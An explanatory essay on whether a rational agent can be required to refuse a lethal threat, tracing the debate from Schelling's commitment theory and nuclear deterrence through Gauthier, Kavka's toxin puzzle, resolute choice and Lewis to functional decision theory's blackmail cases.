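# Refusing deadly threats: whether a rational policy can require an agent to accept its own death

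## Threats, commitments and the lethal blackmail case

Threats pose a stubborn problem for decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given what it wants and believes. If everyone knows that an agent never gives in, threatening it is pointless and people mostly leave it alone, which is a good reason to be such an agent. But threateners occasionally misjudge people and threaten such an agent anyway. The agent then has to refuse and accept whatever harm follows, even death, perhaps over a demand it could easily have met.

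Philosophers debated a version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s when discussing nuclear deterrence, since a government can have good reason to promise a retaliation that it would have no good reason to carry out. The debate returned in 2017 with functional decision theory, according to which refusing can be rational even for someone already facing the threat. Few academic decision theorists accept that theory. One who does thinks the exotic examples in this literature are mostly versions of the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer (*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory*, 2026).

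### Why people doubt a costly threat

Many of the debate's assumptions about threats come from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reserved the word "threat" for a declaration that, if the other party fails to comply, one will do something one would plainly rather not do. In his terms, a homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will shoot is making a threat, but if she says that she will call the police, she is only giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway.

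Threats in this sense are hard to make credible. One of Schelling's examples is a person who threatens to blow up everyone in the room, himself included, unless someone closes the window. If nobody does, the threat has failed and he would gain nothing from the explosion, which he still has no wish to set off. The others can work this out too, so they leave the window open.

Schelling argued that such a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as much as the target, or more. Suppose a man threatens to set off an explosion that would kill them both unless the target closes a window. A target who would rather close the window than die will close it, however much the explosion would hurt the other man, provided the target believes the threat. Schelling made the same point about states in *The Art of Commitment*, where he called it a paradox of deterrence.

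To be believed, the threatener has to commit himself, changing his own situation so that he would actually carry out the threat. A commitment is an intention, promise or device that settles a later choice in advance. He can stake his reputation on following through, sign a contract that penalises him for backing down, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. He can also remove the choice, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. Once the other driver sees this, avoiding the crash is up to him alone. Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe this, saying that commitment leaves the "last clear chance" with the other side.

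The idea also applies where there is no threat. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and a seller who knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because both know he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he really would rather walk away, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The penalty has to be big enough. With a forfeit of only $3,000, the buyer would still gain by paying anything up to $17,000, and a seller who realised this would hold out for close to $17,000.

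Targets can use the same tactic. Somebody who has visibly bound himself to refuse gives the threatener nothing to win, and a person too obstinate to heed threats may never receive one. Schelling thought genuine obstinacy worked better than pretence because it is more convincing. But he added two cautions that cover most of the later argument. If the obstinacy fails to convince and the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose. Obstinacy also has to come before the threat, because it is useless once the target receives a threat that the threatener can no longer withdraw.

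### Acts, dispositions and policies

Schelling's second caution assumes that one should judge obstinacy by what it achieves from now on. Whether that is right depends on what one is judging.

An act is a single choice at a single moment, such as paying this blackmailer today. A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way, and it matters here because other people may be able to detect it. A bad temper, for example, can protect its owner for years without an outburst, because people who know about it take care. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in each situation it may meet, such as "never pay a blackmailer". An agent can compare policies before living by any of them, which is hard to do with a temper. Adopting a policy doesn't guarantee having the matching disposition, since a person can resolve to get up earlier and still stay in bed.

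A disposition to refuse threats can be good for an agent even when the act of refusing is bad for him. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy is considering blackmail. If he refuses to pay and exposes her, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer, so once she has made her demand, paying is the better act. Stormy can predict that he will see it this way, so she blackmails him. If she had known that he would expose her even though it would hurt him too, she would have kept quiet, and he would have kept his money and his secret.

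MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, complains that the dispute keeps shifting between such levels. Evidence about which kind of person does best over a lifetime need not be evidence about which act is right on a given occasion. He compares chess, where checkmate decides the winner, but a player who thinks only about checkmate does worse than one who uses rules of thumb about openings and queens. The complaint is fair, and worth remembering whenever someone writes that a theory "wins".

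### Three theories of choice

Three decision theories appear throughout the debate.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose effects she expects to be best. When comparing her options, she holds fixed everything the act cannot influence, including the past.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. An act's correlation with good outcomes counts in its favour, even when the act does not cause them.

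Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure that can run, or be predicted, in more than one place. Under FDT, the agent should choose the output that gives the best results across all those places. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent and someone who predicts her accurately are related in a similar way, and Yudkowsky and Soares think she should take that into account when she chooses.

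The theories recommend different choices in two cases from their paper. In the first, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The CDT agent defects, since her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. The EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. The FDT agent cooperates because she and her twin follow the same decision procedure, and both do better if it outputs "cooperate" than if it outputs "defect".

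In the imaginary world of the second case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. On the usual reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion and a lesion, unlike a twin, does not copy or predict anybody's reasoning. According to MacAskill, the theories differ in which correlations matter. Under CDT only what the act causes matters, under EDT every correlation does, and under FDT a particular few matter in addition to the causal ones. He doubts that anyone can say exactly which few.

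### Mechanical Blackmail

The main example of blackmail in the FDT paper is Mechanical Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares took from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would do $1,000,000 of damage to each of them, and the blackmailer cannot stop the program herself. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions about the agent are perfect. When the program starts, it sends the agent a letter. The agent has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

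The blackmailer has handed her threat to a machine, so nobody can doubt that it will be carried out, and the target has what Schelling calls the "last clear chance" to avoid the harm. Schelling observed that after a threat has failed, both parties usually want some way of undoing it, but the program makes that impossible too. The target can still influence the blackmailer's earlier decision whether to start the program, because that decision depends on what she expects the target to do.

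In the paper, Carl follows CDT, Eve follows EDT and Fiona follows FDT. Carl and Eve both pay. The program is already running, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, whether they judge an act by its effects, as Carl does, or by what it indicates about the outcome, as Eve does. The blackmailer knows they reason this way, so blackmailing them was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Carl and Eve would themselves pay in advance for a device that bound them to refuse. If the blackmailer is otherwise sure to target them, the device is worth buying at any price below $1,000.

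Fiona refuses without needing a commitment device. She reasons that if her way of deciding leads her to pay, the letter comes and she loses $1,000, but if it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and never starts the program. The second outcome is better, so she refuses even while holding the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this conclusion is odd, but they think it is correct and that blackmailers leave Fiona alone because she reasons this way.

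### The lethal version

*Quantum suicide, decision theory, and the multiverse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises the stakes from a million dollars, a loss people can recover from, to the agent's life. The blackmailer can now cast a curse that will kill both her and the agent unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she has cast it, she cannot lift it herself. She does not want to die, so she casts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent learns by letter that the curse is active.

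The structure and the recommendations are the same as before. Carl and Eve pay and live. Fiona refuses, and both women die. The post's writer thinks this shows that FDT is broken, and explained in the comments that the harm had to be fatal because death so obviously rules out gaining from the policy later.

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| As an act, with the letter in hand | The agent lives and is $1,000 poorer | The agent and the blackmailer both die |
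| As a policy, before any letter | The curse comes, and the agent pays $1,000 and lives | The curse almost certainly never comes, and the agent loses nothing |

Both rows are correct, but they favor opposite choices. There is little dispute about the lower row. The 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* discusses a milder blackmail case, with $100 at stake, and remarks that everyone agrees one should commit to refusing beforehand if one can. The dispute is over whether the lower row is relevant to someone who is already in the upper one. Schwarz, discussing a victim who could escape ruin for a single dollar, thinks it is not: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Once the letter has come, the victim can choose only between paying and suffering the harm.

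An agent who would pay if the letter arrived doesn't get the protection of being someone who refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts well would foresee the payment and send the letter. One commenter under the LessWrong post uses this to defend refusal, arguing that only people who really would go through with it get the protection, so it makes little sense to blame them for going through with it. That is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to keep the protection without having to refuse when threatened. It is a weaker reply to someone who asks what Fiona should do now, since a person who was sensible to make a bargain can still regret it and wonder whether to keep it.

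Taken literally, the story cannot happen to Fiona, because she would refuse and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would therefore never send her a letter. Several commenters concluded that it is meaningless to ask what she should do with one. The usual fix is to let the blackmailer make very rare mistakes, as Schwarz does in his own version, and the word "almost" in the table allows for this. How rare the mistakes must be for refusal to remain the better policy is a separate and important question.

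There are also everyday reasons to refuse blackmail. A blackmailer who has received $1,000 may well come back for more, and a commenter on the post imagines the victim paying until she has nothing left and wishes she had refused at the start. A causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because it concerns what paying now will cause later. To remove it and isolate the real disagreement, Schwarz stipulates that the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, and another commenter makes the curse work only once. The victim can then live by paying $1,000, her death would deter no one, and her only reason to refuse is that refusing was the better policy.

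Schwarz calls it insane for a theory to still recommend refusal at this point, but concedes that this is not much of an objection, since Yudkowsky and Soares would call it irrational to pay and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. The two sides can still argue about the claims their reactions rest on, which concern what a commitment is, whether a good disposition makes the acts it produces rational, and what it means for one theory to do better than another.

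"Self-harm" in this debate means knowingly choosing an act that leaves oneself worse off than an available alternative would, up to and including one's own death. It does not refer to self-injury in the medical sense, nor does it include merely taking a risk. A person who adopts the policy of refusing threats accepts a tiny chance of being killed for it, much like someone crossing a road, and may be better off for having accepted it. The self-harm comes later, and only for the unlucky agent who receives the letter, has the $1,000 in the bank, and chooses not to pay. She dies because she keeps to a policy she adopted for her own good, not to save a child or a country.

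## The view that a rational commitment makes it rational to carry it out

The philosopher David Gauthier defended choices like Fiona's more than thirty years before Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about FDT. In "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984), he argued that if making a commitment is an agent's best option, then carrying it out is rational too, even if doing so has become pointless and ruinous. His main case was nuclear retaliation, where the committed party makes the threat, but the reasoning also applies to the party being threatened. Parfit (2001) reports that Gauthier once accepted that it could be rational to ignore a threat while knowing that the threatener would then kill both parties. Gauthier had retreated from this by *Assure and Threaten* (1994), but his early position is still the simplest defence of refusing deadly threats, since it requires neither a twin nor a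 perfect predictor.

### When a threat is worth making

Davion (1995), in *Souci et connexion dans l'éthique de la politique générale*, describes Gauthier's nation as wanting no nuclear strikes at all and, failing that, as few as possible. Its leaders believe a sincere threat to retaliate is the best way to prevent an attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, striking back will only add to the destruction, so the threat is as hard to believe as the ones Schelling described. Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, sums up the apparent result: "Deterrence, it seems, is an irrational policy among fully rational actors."

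Schelling's remedies were to make retaliation worthwhile, for instance by staking one's reputation on it, or to take the decision away from the leaders. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, points out that the puzzle disappears when either remedy is available. It also disappears if a bluff would work. Gauthier's claim is about leaders who have none of these options and can deter the enemy only by really intending to retaliate.

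A little algebra gives the condition under which they should form that intention. Let no attack be worth 1, an attack followed by retaliation 0, and an attack without retaliation *a*, somewhere in between. Let *p* be the probability of attack if the nation threatens, and *q* the probability if it does not. A nation that makes the threat will retaliate if the enemy attacks, and a nation that makes no threat will not. The expected values are then:

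- with the threat: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*
- without it: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × *a* = 1 − *q*(1 − *a*)

Threatening is better when 1 − *p* is the larger of the two, which is to say when *p* < *q*(1 − *a*).

Suppose that *a* is 0.2 and that *q*, the chance of attack without a threat, is 0.5. The threat is worth making if it brings the chance of attack below 0.4. If it brings the chance down to 0.1, the nation's expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.9. One time in ten, though, the enemy attacks despite the threat, and the leaders must choose between retaliating, which is worth 0, and not retaliating, which is worth 0.2.

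A bluff that deterred the enemy equally well would be better, at 0.92, because the leaders could hold their fire. So a sincere threat is better only if a bluff would deter less well. Davion notes that many theorists ruled out bluffing over nuclear weapons, since other nations might discover the truth and the government would have to hide it from its own citizens.

The calculation also assumes that retaliation is certain to follow an attack. Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's reasoning is sensible only where a precommitment makes retaliation certain. Gauthier has no such precommitment to appeal to, so he needs leaders who will retaliate because they think it rational.

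### Why the cost counts only once

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the threat can be worth making. The dispute is over Gauthier's next step, that if it is rational to make the threat, it is rational to carry it out. In the passages Davion quotes, Gauthier complains that people who call deterrence irrational look only at the loss when it fails. On his account, leaders already weigh that loss against the benefit of success, each multiplied by its probability, when they decide whether to form the intention to retaliate, so weighing it again after an attack would count it twice.

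Gauthier acknowledged that someone who retaliates after deterrence has failed gains nothing by it, sets no example and does not improve his prospects. Such a person retaliates only because the policy's expected payoff depended on his willingness to do so. Gauthier thought that a fully rational agent assesses large stretches of his conduct together rather than judging each act by his situation at the time.

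MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the case for this view by comparing two kinds of agent. A "straightforward maximizer" picks the best act at every choice. A "disposition maximizer" picks the best disposition to have and then acts on it. In the example above, a nation of the first kind cannot make a credible threat and gets only 0.6, while a nation of the second kind can expect 0.9. Since both nations have the same enemy and the same aims, and the second serves those aims better, it seems odd to call the first the rational one.

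The comparison favours having the disposition, but it is not yet a reason to act on it. To supply that reason, Gauthier relied on the premise that nobody can sincerely intend to do what she expects to have no good reason to do. If a rational agent can form the intention to retaliate, this premise implies that she would have good reason to retaliate. In a conference draft that Lewis quotes, Gauthier wrote that someone who accepts deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Lewis replied that intending today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, and that the first can be right even if the second is wrong.

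MacIntosh observes that the inference looks like wishful thinking, because it concludes that retaliation is rational from the fact that it would be useful if it were. He allows that there may be more to the inference, since what is rational, unlike what is true, may depend on what serves an agent's aims. Even so, one can reason in the opposite direction. If retaliating is plainly irrational, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, then a rational agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, however useful that intention would be.

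### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka, who had written about the paradoxes of deterrence in 1978, devised a case in 1983 that isolates the premise about intentions. As Levy (2009) presents it in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, a trustworthy billionaire offers you $1 million if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of pain and no other harm. A brain scanner will check your intention tonight, and if you have it, the money arrives tomorrow morning, whether or not you go on to drink the toxin.

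Kavka argued that you cannot win the money, though it looks easy to get. By tomorrow afternoon you will already have been paid or not, and drinking will change only how you feel. You will therefore have a good reason not to drink and no good reason to drink, and you know this tonight. If you can't intend to do something that you know you will have no good reason to do, you can't form the intention to drink, and the scanner will not detect one.

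Gauthier agreed with Kavka about intentions but thought a person could win the million, so he had to hold that drinking the toxin is rational. He relied on what Levy calls the Rational Action Principle, that if it is rational to intend an act in circumstances one foresees, and those circumstances come about, then it is rational to perform the act, whatever one prefers by then. The reason for drinking is backward-looking, like the reason for keeping a promise, and comes entirely from the intention formed the night before.

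Gauthier also defended drinking on grounds of self-interest. Someone who intends to drink the toxin and then does so gets $1 million and a day of pain, which is far better than getting neither. She would do better still to take the money without drinking, but if she plans to do that, she does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. The best plan she can actually adopt therefore includes drinking.

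Levy thinks that this fails to exclude the possibility that it can be advantageous to make oneself irrational. On that view, the million is a good reason to acquire the intention by whatever means work, but no reason to swallow the toxin. Calling the intention a promise to oneself doesn't help either. As Levy points out, the purpose of the promise was to get rich, which has been achieved once the money is in the bank. Breaking the promise then harms no one and spares the promiser a day of pain.

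MacIntosh adds a variation in which the billionaire offers $1 million for drinking the toxin right now. Anyone could intend to drink it, because the reward would depend on the act rather than on the intention. Likewise, leaders who could not bring themselves to intend a pointless retaliation could still arrange for it by pressing a button today that made it automatic. They would have an ordinary reason to press it, because doing so has a high chance of preventing an attack and a low chance of leading to disaster.

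The toxin case is also easier for Gauthier to defend than retaliation is. By the time the agent has to drink, her plan has already succeeded, and drinking still leaves her far better off than if she had never adopted it. But an agent has to retaliate only after the plan has failed, when all that remains is the harm of carrying it out. The same is true of Fiona with the letter in her hand. Someone could therefore accept Gauthier's verdict on the toxin and balk at his verdict on the missiles.

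### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen generalized the view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted two ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to drop. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do at each later stage, rules out every plan she would abandon, and chooses the best remaining one. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and later carries it out because she adopted it, provided events have turned out in one of the ways she allowed for.

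The sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't drink the toxin, so she gives up on the money, while the resolute chooser drinks it and collects. In the lethal blackmail case, the sophisticated chooser needs a binding device, as Carl and Eve do, while the resolute chooser refuses without one, as Fiona does. Levy notes that McClennen described such problems as coordination problems within a single person. Like two people, the self who plans and the self who acts can do better by coordinating.

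The great attraction of resolute choice is that it doesn't require a binding device, which costs money and is sometimes unavailable. But as with Gauthier's dispositions, a critic can grant that resoluteness is useful to have and still ask what reason the resolute chooser has to drink the toxin today. McClennen has to answer that having adopted the plan is a reason. That answer is available only to someone who did adopt a plan, whereas Fiona would refuse blackmail even if she had never thought about it before the letter arrived and so had no earlier resolution to keep.

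### Whether permission to threaten is permission to act

Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, made the related moral claim that someone entitled to threaten another person with a harm needs no further moral justification for imposing it when the threat fails. He gives the example of a state that announces that drunk drivers must pay into a fund for the victims of road accidents, including accidents they did not cause. The state would have no right to take their money for this purpose without the announcement. Once it has made the announcement, it may collect, because the drivers know what to expect, can avoid paying by staying sober, and had no right to drive drunk.

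Gauthier concluded that both the nuclear threat and its execution could be permissible. Dworkin also reasoned from the threat to its execution, but he condemned both. He thought that the bombing was wrong because the threat was, "and not the other way round". Nuclear retaliation would kill children, hospital patients and millions of others who take no part in an attack. Dworkin thought it wrong to threaten these people because he saw no way to justify to them a plan that works only by putting them in danger.

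Dworkin did not extend the claim to rationality, although he had some sympathy for Gauthier there. Like Schelling, he thought that a bargainer can do well to commit himself to a price, even though he will regret it if the other side walks away. He saw no reason why the same principles should not apply to nuclear threats, provided that the expected gains exceed the expected losses. But he agreed with Kavka and Lewis that a person who carries out such a threat acts irrationally, though she need not be irrational herself, since she is keeping a commitment that it was rational to make. He added that being entitled to do something doesn't necessarily give one a reason to do it.

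### Choosing again after the attack

Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh sets out in detail, accepts for the sake of argument Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it was rational to be disposed to do it. The best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after an attack it is to hold fire, which in the example above is worth 0.2 instead of 0. The agent still has time to choose a disposition between the attack and the response, so retaliation is irrational by Gauthier's own standard. Since Gauthier also thinks that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, intending to retaliate was irrational from the start.

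Gauthier's natural defence is that reconsidering the threat after deterrence fails counts the risk of failure twice, since the leaders allowed for it when they made the threat. Dworkin supports him, arguing that failure alone is no ground for revising a strategy, because failure was always possible. One would need to find, for example, that one had miscalculated the odds or that one's values had changed. MacIntosh replies that the two calculations are about different situations, because the disposition to retaliate might prevent an attack beforehand but can only cause harm once the attack has happened.

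Both seem right. An attack isn't evidence that the leaders were wrong to make the threat, but they can ask what would be best now without such evidence.

Gauthier could answer that a nation which would ask this question after an attack will not deter anyone, so it is best to be the kind of agent that does not ask. MacIntosh thinks the same objection applies to this answer, because after an attack it is best to be the kind of agent that does ask. He can find no principled reason to give the earlier choice authority over the later one, which is also closer to the act. That authority would have been useful, but he thinks this doesn't show that the earlier choice has it.

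MacIntosh's complaint that the earlier choice is arbitrary is perhaps too strong. The nation makes that choice at the last point when it can still affect what the enemy does, and so at the last point when the plan can be assessed as a whole. A defender of resolute choice would add that choosing afresh at every stage is the habit in dispute, and that it leaves the agent with 0.6 instead of 0.9. These points don't refute MacIntosh, who can say that it was better to have been resolute and that it is better now to stop.

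Davion criticizes Gauthier's contrast between judging single acts and judging whole policies. She argues that one can judge whole policies and still re-examine them, and her "reconsideration principle" requires it. On this principle, the results of a policy justify it at a given time only if the policy is likely to do some good then or later. She cites the usual argument against punishing an innocent person to calm the public, which is that a policy of doing so would destroy trust in the courts once people found out. The reason for judging the policy instead of the single act in this case is to get better results, and Davion sees no sense in keeping a policy once it can produce only bad ones. Her principle would spare leaders from retaliating pointlessly, but an enemy who knew they accepted it would expect them to drop the threat as soon as he attacked, so the threat would not deter him.

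The leaders could keep the deterrent by making the disposition irrevocable, and MacIntosh considers whether this would rescue Gauthier's view. It would be like installing a doomsday machine in one's own head, which could be rational because the machine would probably never go off. But Gauthier wanted retaliation to be a free and rational choice at the time, and MacIntosh doubts that it would be a choice at all. He compares the agent to a poisoner who repents after his victim has drunk the soup. The poisoner killed freely, but he did not choose the killing after the soup was gone. Gauthier's standard would also make impossible demands on an agent with the machine in her head, since before the attack she ought to make herself unable to hold back from retaliating, yet after it she ought to hold back.

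### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh nevertheless agreed with Gauthier that retaliation can be rational. He thought that both Gauthier and his critics had wrongly assumed that the agent's preferences stay fixed. If a nation wants to minimize harm and could best do so by changing its preferences, it ought to change them. Before any attack, its leaders should come to want harm minimized unless someone attacks, and to want retaliation above everything if someone does. This deters an enemy who sees it. If the enemy attacks anyway, the leaders retaliate because that is now what they most want. They have no reason to change back, because they no longer have the preference that would have given them one.

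Lewis had noted in a footnote that something like this was the best case for Gauthier. To form an intention, an agent has to implant in itself something that will move it to act, presumably a desire, and not just mutter "I shall." Acting on that desire is rational in at least one sense, but Lewis thought it a minimal sense if the desire conflicts with everything else the agent wants. MacIntosh's answer was to change the agent's whole set of preferences so that none of the others conflicts with the new one.

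MacIntosh holds that it can be rational to satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, though this may sound strange, and compares this to making a will. Someone who makes a will because she wants her family to inherit her money won't be there to enjoy the result or even to want it, and nobody thinks her irrational for that. She wanted her family to inherit the money, whether or not she could enjoy seeing it happen.

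This is a coherent way to make a ruinous commitment rational to keep, but it differs from Gauthier's defence and would change the lethal blackmail case a good deal. Before the letter arrived, Fiona would need to have come to want to refuse more than she wanted to live. Refusing would then give her what she most wanted, and she would be harming herself only by the standard of her earlier preferences. In the original case, Fiona has made no such change and still wants to live.

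## The view that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts

Gauthier and many of his critics agreed that intending an act and performing it must be rational or irrational together. Gregory Kavka, David Lewis and Derek Parfit rejected this. They thought an agent can have excellent reasons to become someone who ignores threats, or who carries out her own, and still act irrationally when she ignores a threat or carries one out. On this view, Fiona is right to want to be a refuser before any letter arrives, but if one arrives and she refuses, she makes a mistake that kills her.

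Many people will find both judgments plausible. But Fiona would have to become a refuser while believing that refusing would be a mistake, and it is unclear whether a rational person can do that.

### Kavka's special deterrent situation

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) began with ethics rather than self-interest. He imagined a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. Its leaders know that if the enemy destroyed their country in a surprise attack, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity.

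Kavka called this a "special deterrent situation". An agent is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
- This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The stakes are very high, and weighing the possible harms by their probabilities strongly favours having the intention.
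- If the offence occurred anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the harm.

He expected such situations to be rare, since bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

Kavka argued that the agent ought to form the intention by assuming that, when enough is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results. Many people reject that principle, so he restricted it to acts that would avert a disaster involving serious injustice and that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Even someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately can accept the restricted version, because the intention will probably prevent the attack, in which case nobody dies.

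It follows that forming the intention is right although acting on it would be wrong. This contradicts what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to form an intention to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. Someone who sets out to murder a person, and fails only because the victim has a heart attack first, is as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional makes little difference. A man who means to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again deserves no credit when the neighbour happens to keep quiet.

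Kavka thought deterrent intentions were an exception. People normally intend an act because they want to do it or want what it will bring about. A deterrer wants to have the intention so that she never has to act on it, and she may have no desire to retaliate. She wants what Kavka called "autonomous effects", the effects of having an intention that do not depend on carrying it out. These effects are usually trivial, which is why people can judge most intentions by the intended act, but in deterrence they include preventing a war.

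Kavka drew two further, stranger conclusions. One is that a good and rational person cannot form the intention she ought to form. If she does not accept the conclusive moral reasons against retaliating, she is not good, and if she accepts them but is disposed to retaliate anyway, she is not rational. She can pledge to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful person could form it easily. Kavka therefore had to question the Right-Good Principle, according to which an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

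The other conclusion is that the good person ought to try to become worse. She might enter a re-education programme hoping to become vengeful, much as a lazy but ambitious student enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. This conflicts with the Virtue Preservation Principle, that it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose. Kavka noticed that people have mixed reactions to such cases. We may most admire someone who sincerely tries to corrupt herself but fails. Someone who refuses to try and lets the disaster happen seems too fond of his own purity, and when someone succeeds, we wonder how good she was to begin with.

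Kavka was willing to give up only the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which he thought should not apply in special deterrent situations. He found it much harder to accept that virtue can prevent right action or that morality can require people to corrupt themselves, and he admitted that he saw no entirely satisfactory solution.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka later answered philosophers who wanted to keep that principle. James Sterba had described a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot his victim unless she hands over her money. The threat will probably work, so he will probably never shoot, but it is still wrong of him to intend to shoot if she refuses. Kavka replied that this gunman is not preventing anything unjust or very harmful. If the victim had stolen the money from him, and he needed it to pay for an emergency operation to save his child's life, it would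 be much less clear that forming the intention was wrong. The reply seems right, but it shows only that Sterba's example does not settle the matter.

### The same puzzle about rationality

The moral argument does not automatically carry over to rationality. A leader who cares nothing for foreigners and wants revenge may have good reason, given his aims, both to intend retaliation and to carry it out, however wicked that would be. To create a parallel puzzle about rationality, Kavka stipulated that the agent does not want revenge for its own sake and knows that, once the offence has occurred, her reasons against retaliating will outweigh her reasons for it. Fiona is similar, since she would rather live than punish the blackmailer.

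Kavka also mentioned a case much closer to hers, in which the agent is the target. A small country may deter a larger one from invading if it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. Whether its intention to resist counts as rational depends on whether we assess it as the result of forming the intention, which serves the country's aims, or as the first step in resisting, which does not. Kavka thought the puzzle arises because these two assessments, which usually agree, differ in this case.

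Kavka rejected Gauthier's principle that an act is rational if it is rational to intend it. Gauthier had argued that without the principle, rational agents could never form some of the intentions they need. Kavka answered that they could form these intentions by exposing themselves to influences that would make them less rational. He joked that reading Gauthier might be one such influence, since Gauthier's argument could persuade people even if it was wrong.

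Gauthier also objected that Kavka's position leaves us calling the same agent both rational and irrational. Kavka saw nothing incoherent in this, because the agent is rational at one time and irrational at another, as people often are. She is unusual in that she rationally chooses her later irrationality. To the argument that agents do better if they are willing to retaliate, Kavka replied that an eccentric billionaire could reward any irrational trait with a fortune. It might then be rational to acquire the trait, but the trait would be no more rational than before. The toxin puzzle, which Kavka thought decisive against Gauthier, was likewise meant to show that an intention can be profitable even when acting on it isn't sensible.

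### Lewis on two acts and one person

Lewis agreed with Kavka that forming an intention and acting on it are different acts and can be judged differently. Gauthier thought this was inconsistent. He suspected that he and Lewis were using words differently, and explained that by calling an act irrational he meant that the agent should not perform it. Lewis replied that he meant the same thing. In his view, the agent should form the intention to retaliate but should not act on it, and it is simply unfortunate that forming the intention might lead her to retaliate.

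He then worried that this answer was too quick, because the two acts belong to one person. If American deterrence worked as Kavka described, the crews of the missile silos and submarines would have done the best thing they could for their country. They would also be ready to massacre people, most of whom had no say in the attack, when there was no country left to defend. Lewis asked what we should think of such a man, "who is benefactor and fiend in one".

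Lewis answered that we should think just that. A person has many moral aspects, and we can admire some and detest others. Only a judge who had to send the whole man to Heaven or Hell would need a single verdict, and Lewis was content to leave that problem to people who believe in such a judge. One could say something similar about Fiona, though her case concerns prudence rather than morality. She was prudent to become a refuser but foolish to refuse, and we need not combine these judgments into one.

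A more serious difficulty for the view, raised in Lewis's footnote, is that forming an intention may mean implanting a desire to carry it out. Lewis replies that acting on such a desire is rational only in a minimal sense. This reply works for an agent who still mostly wants to live, but it would not work for one who had replaced all her conflicting desires, as MacIntosh proposed. The footnote also does not resolve the moral puzzle, because satisfying a desire can be both rational and wicked.

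### Whether real deterrence is like this

Lewis defended the paradox but warned against applying it to actual nuclear policy. He compared it with a puzzle for Christians in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for one's own. Whoever accepts seems to be both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thought a Christian should refuse to draw any conclusion from the story, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He considered the paradoxical version of nuclear deterrence equally bogus.

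The paradox requires someone who knows that retaliation can achieve nothing, and Lewis thought no commander could know this. After a large attack, the commander would know that many explosions had occurred and roughly where some of them were. He would not know how much of the country would survive, or whether the enemy had more missiles to fire. A counterattack might destroy any remaining missiles, stop the war or accomplish nothing. Lewis thought it could be right to launch a counterattack in the hope that it would help.

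Lewis concluded that the military could intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it would be right to do so. An enemy would still find that intention terrifying, so the country didn't need a worse one. Plans for massive strikes existed, but he pointed out that having a plan doesn't mean intending to follow it.

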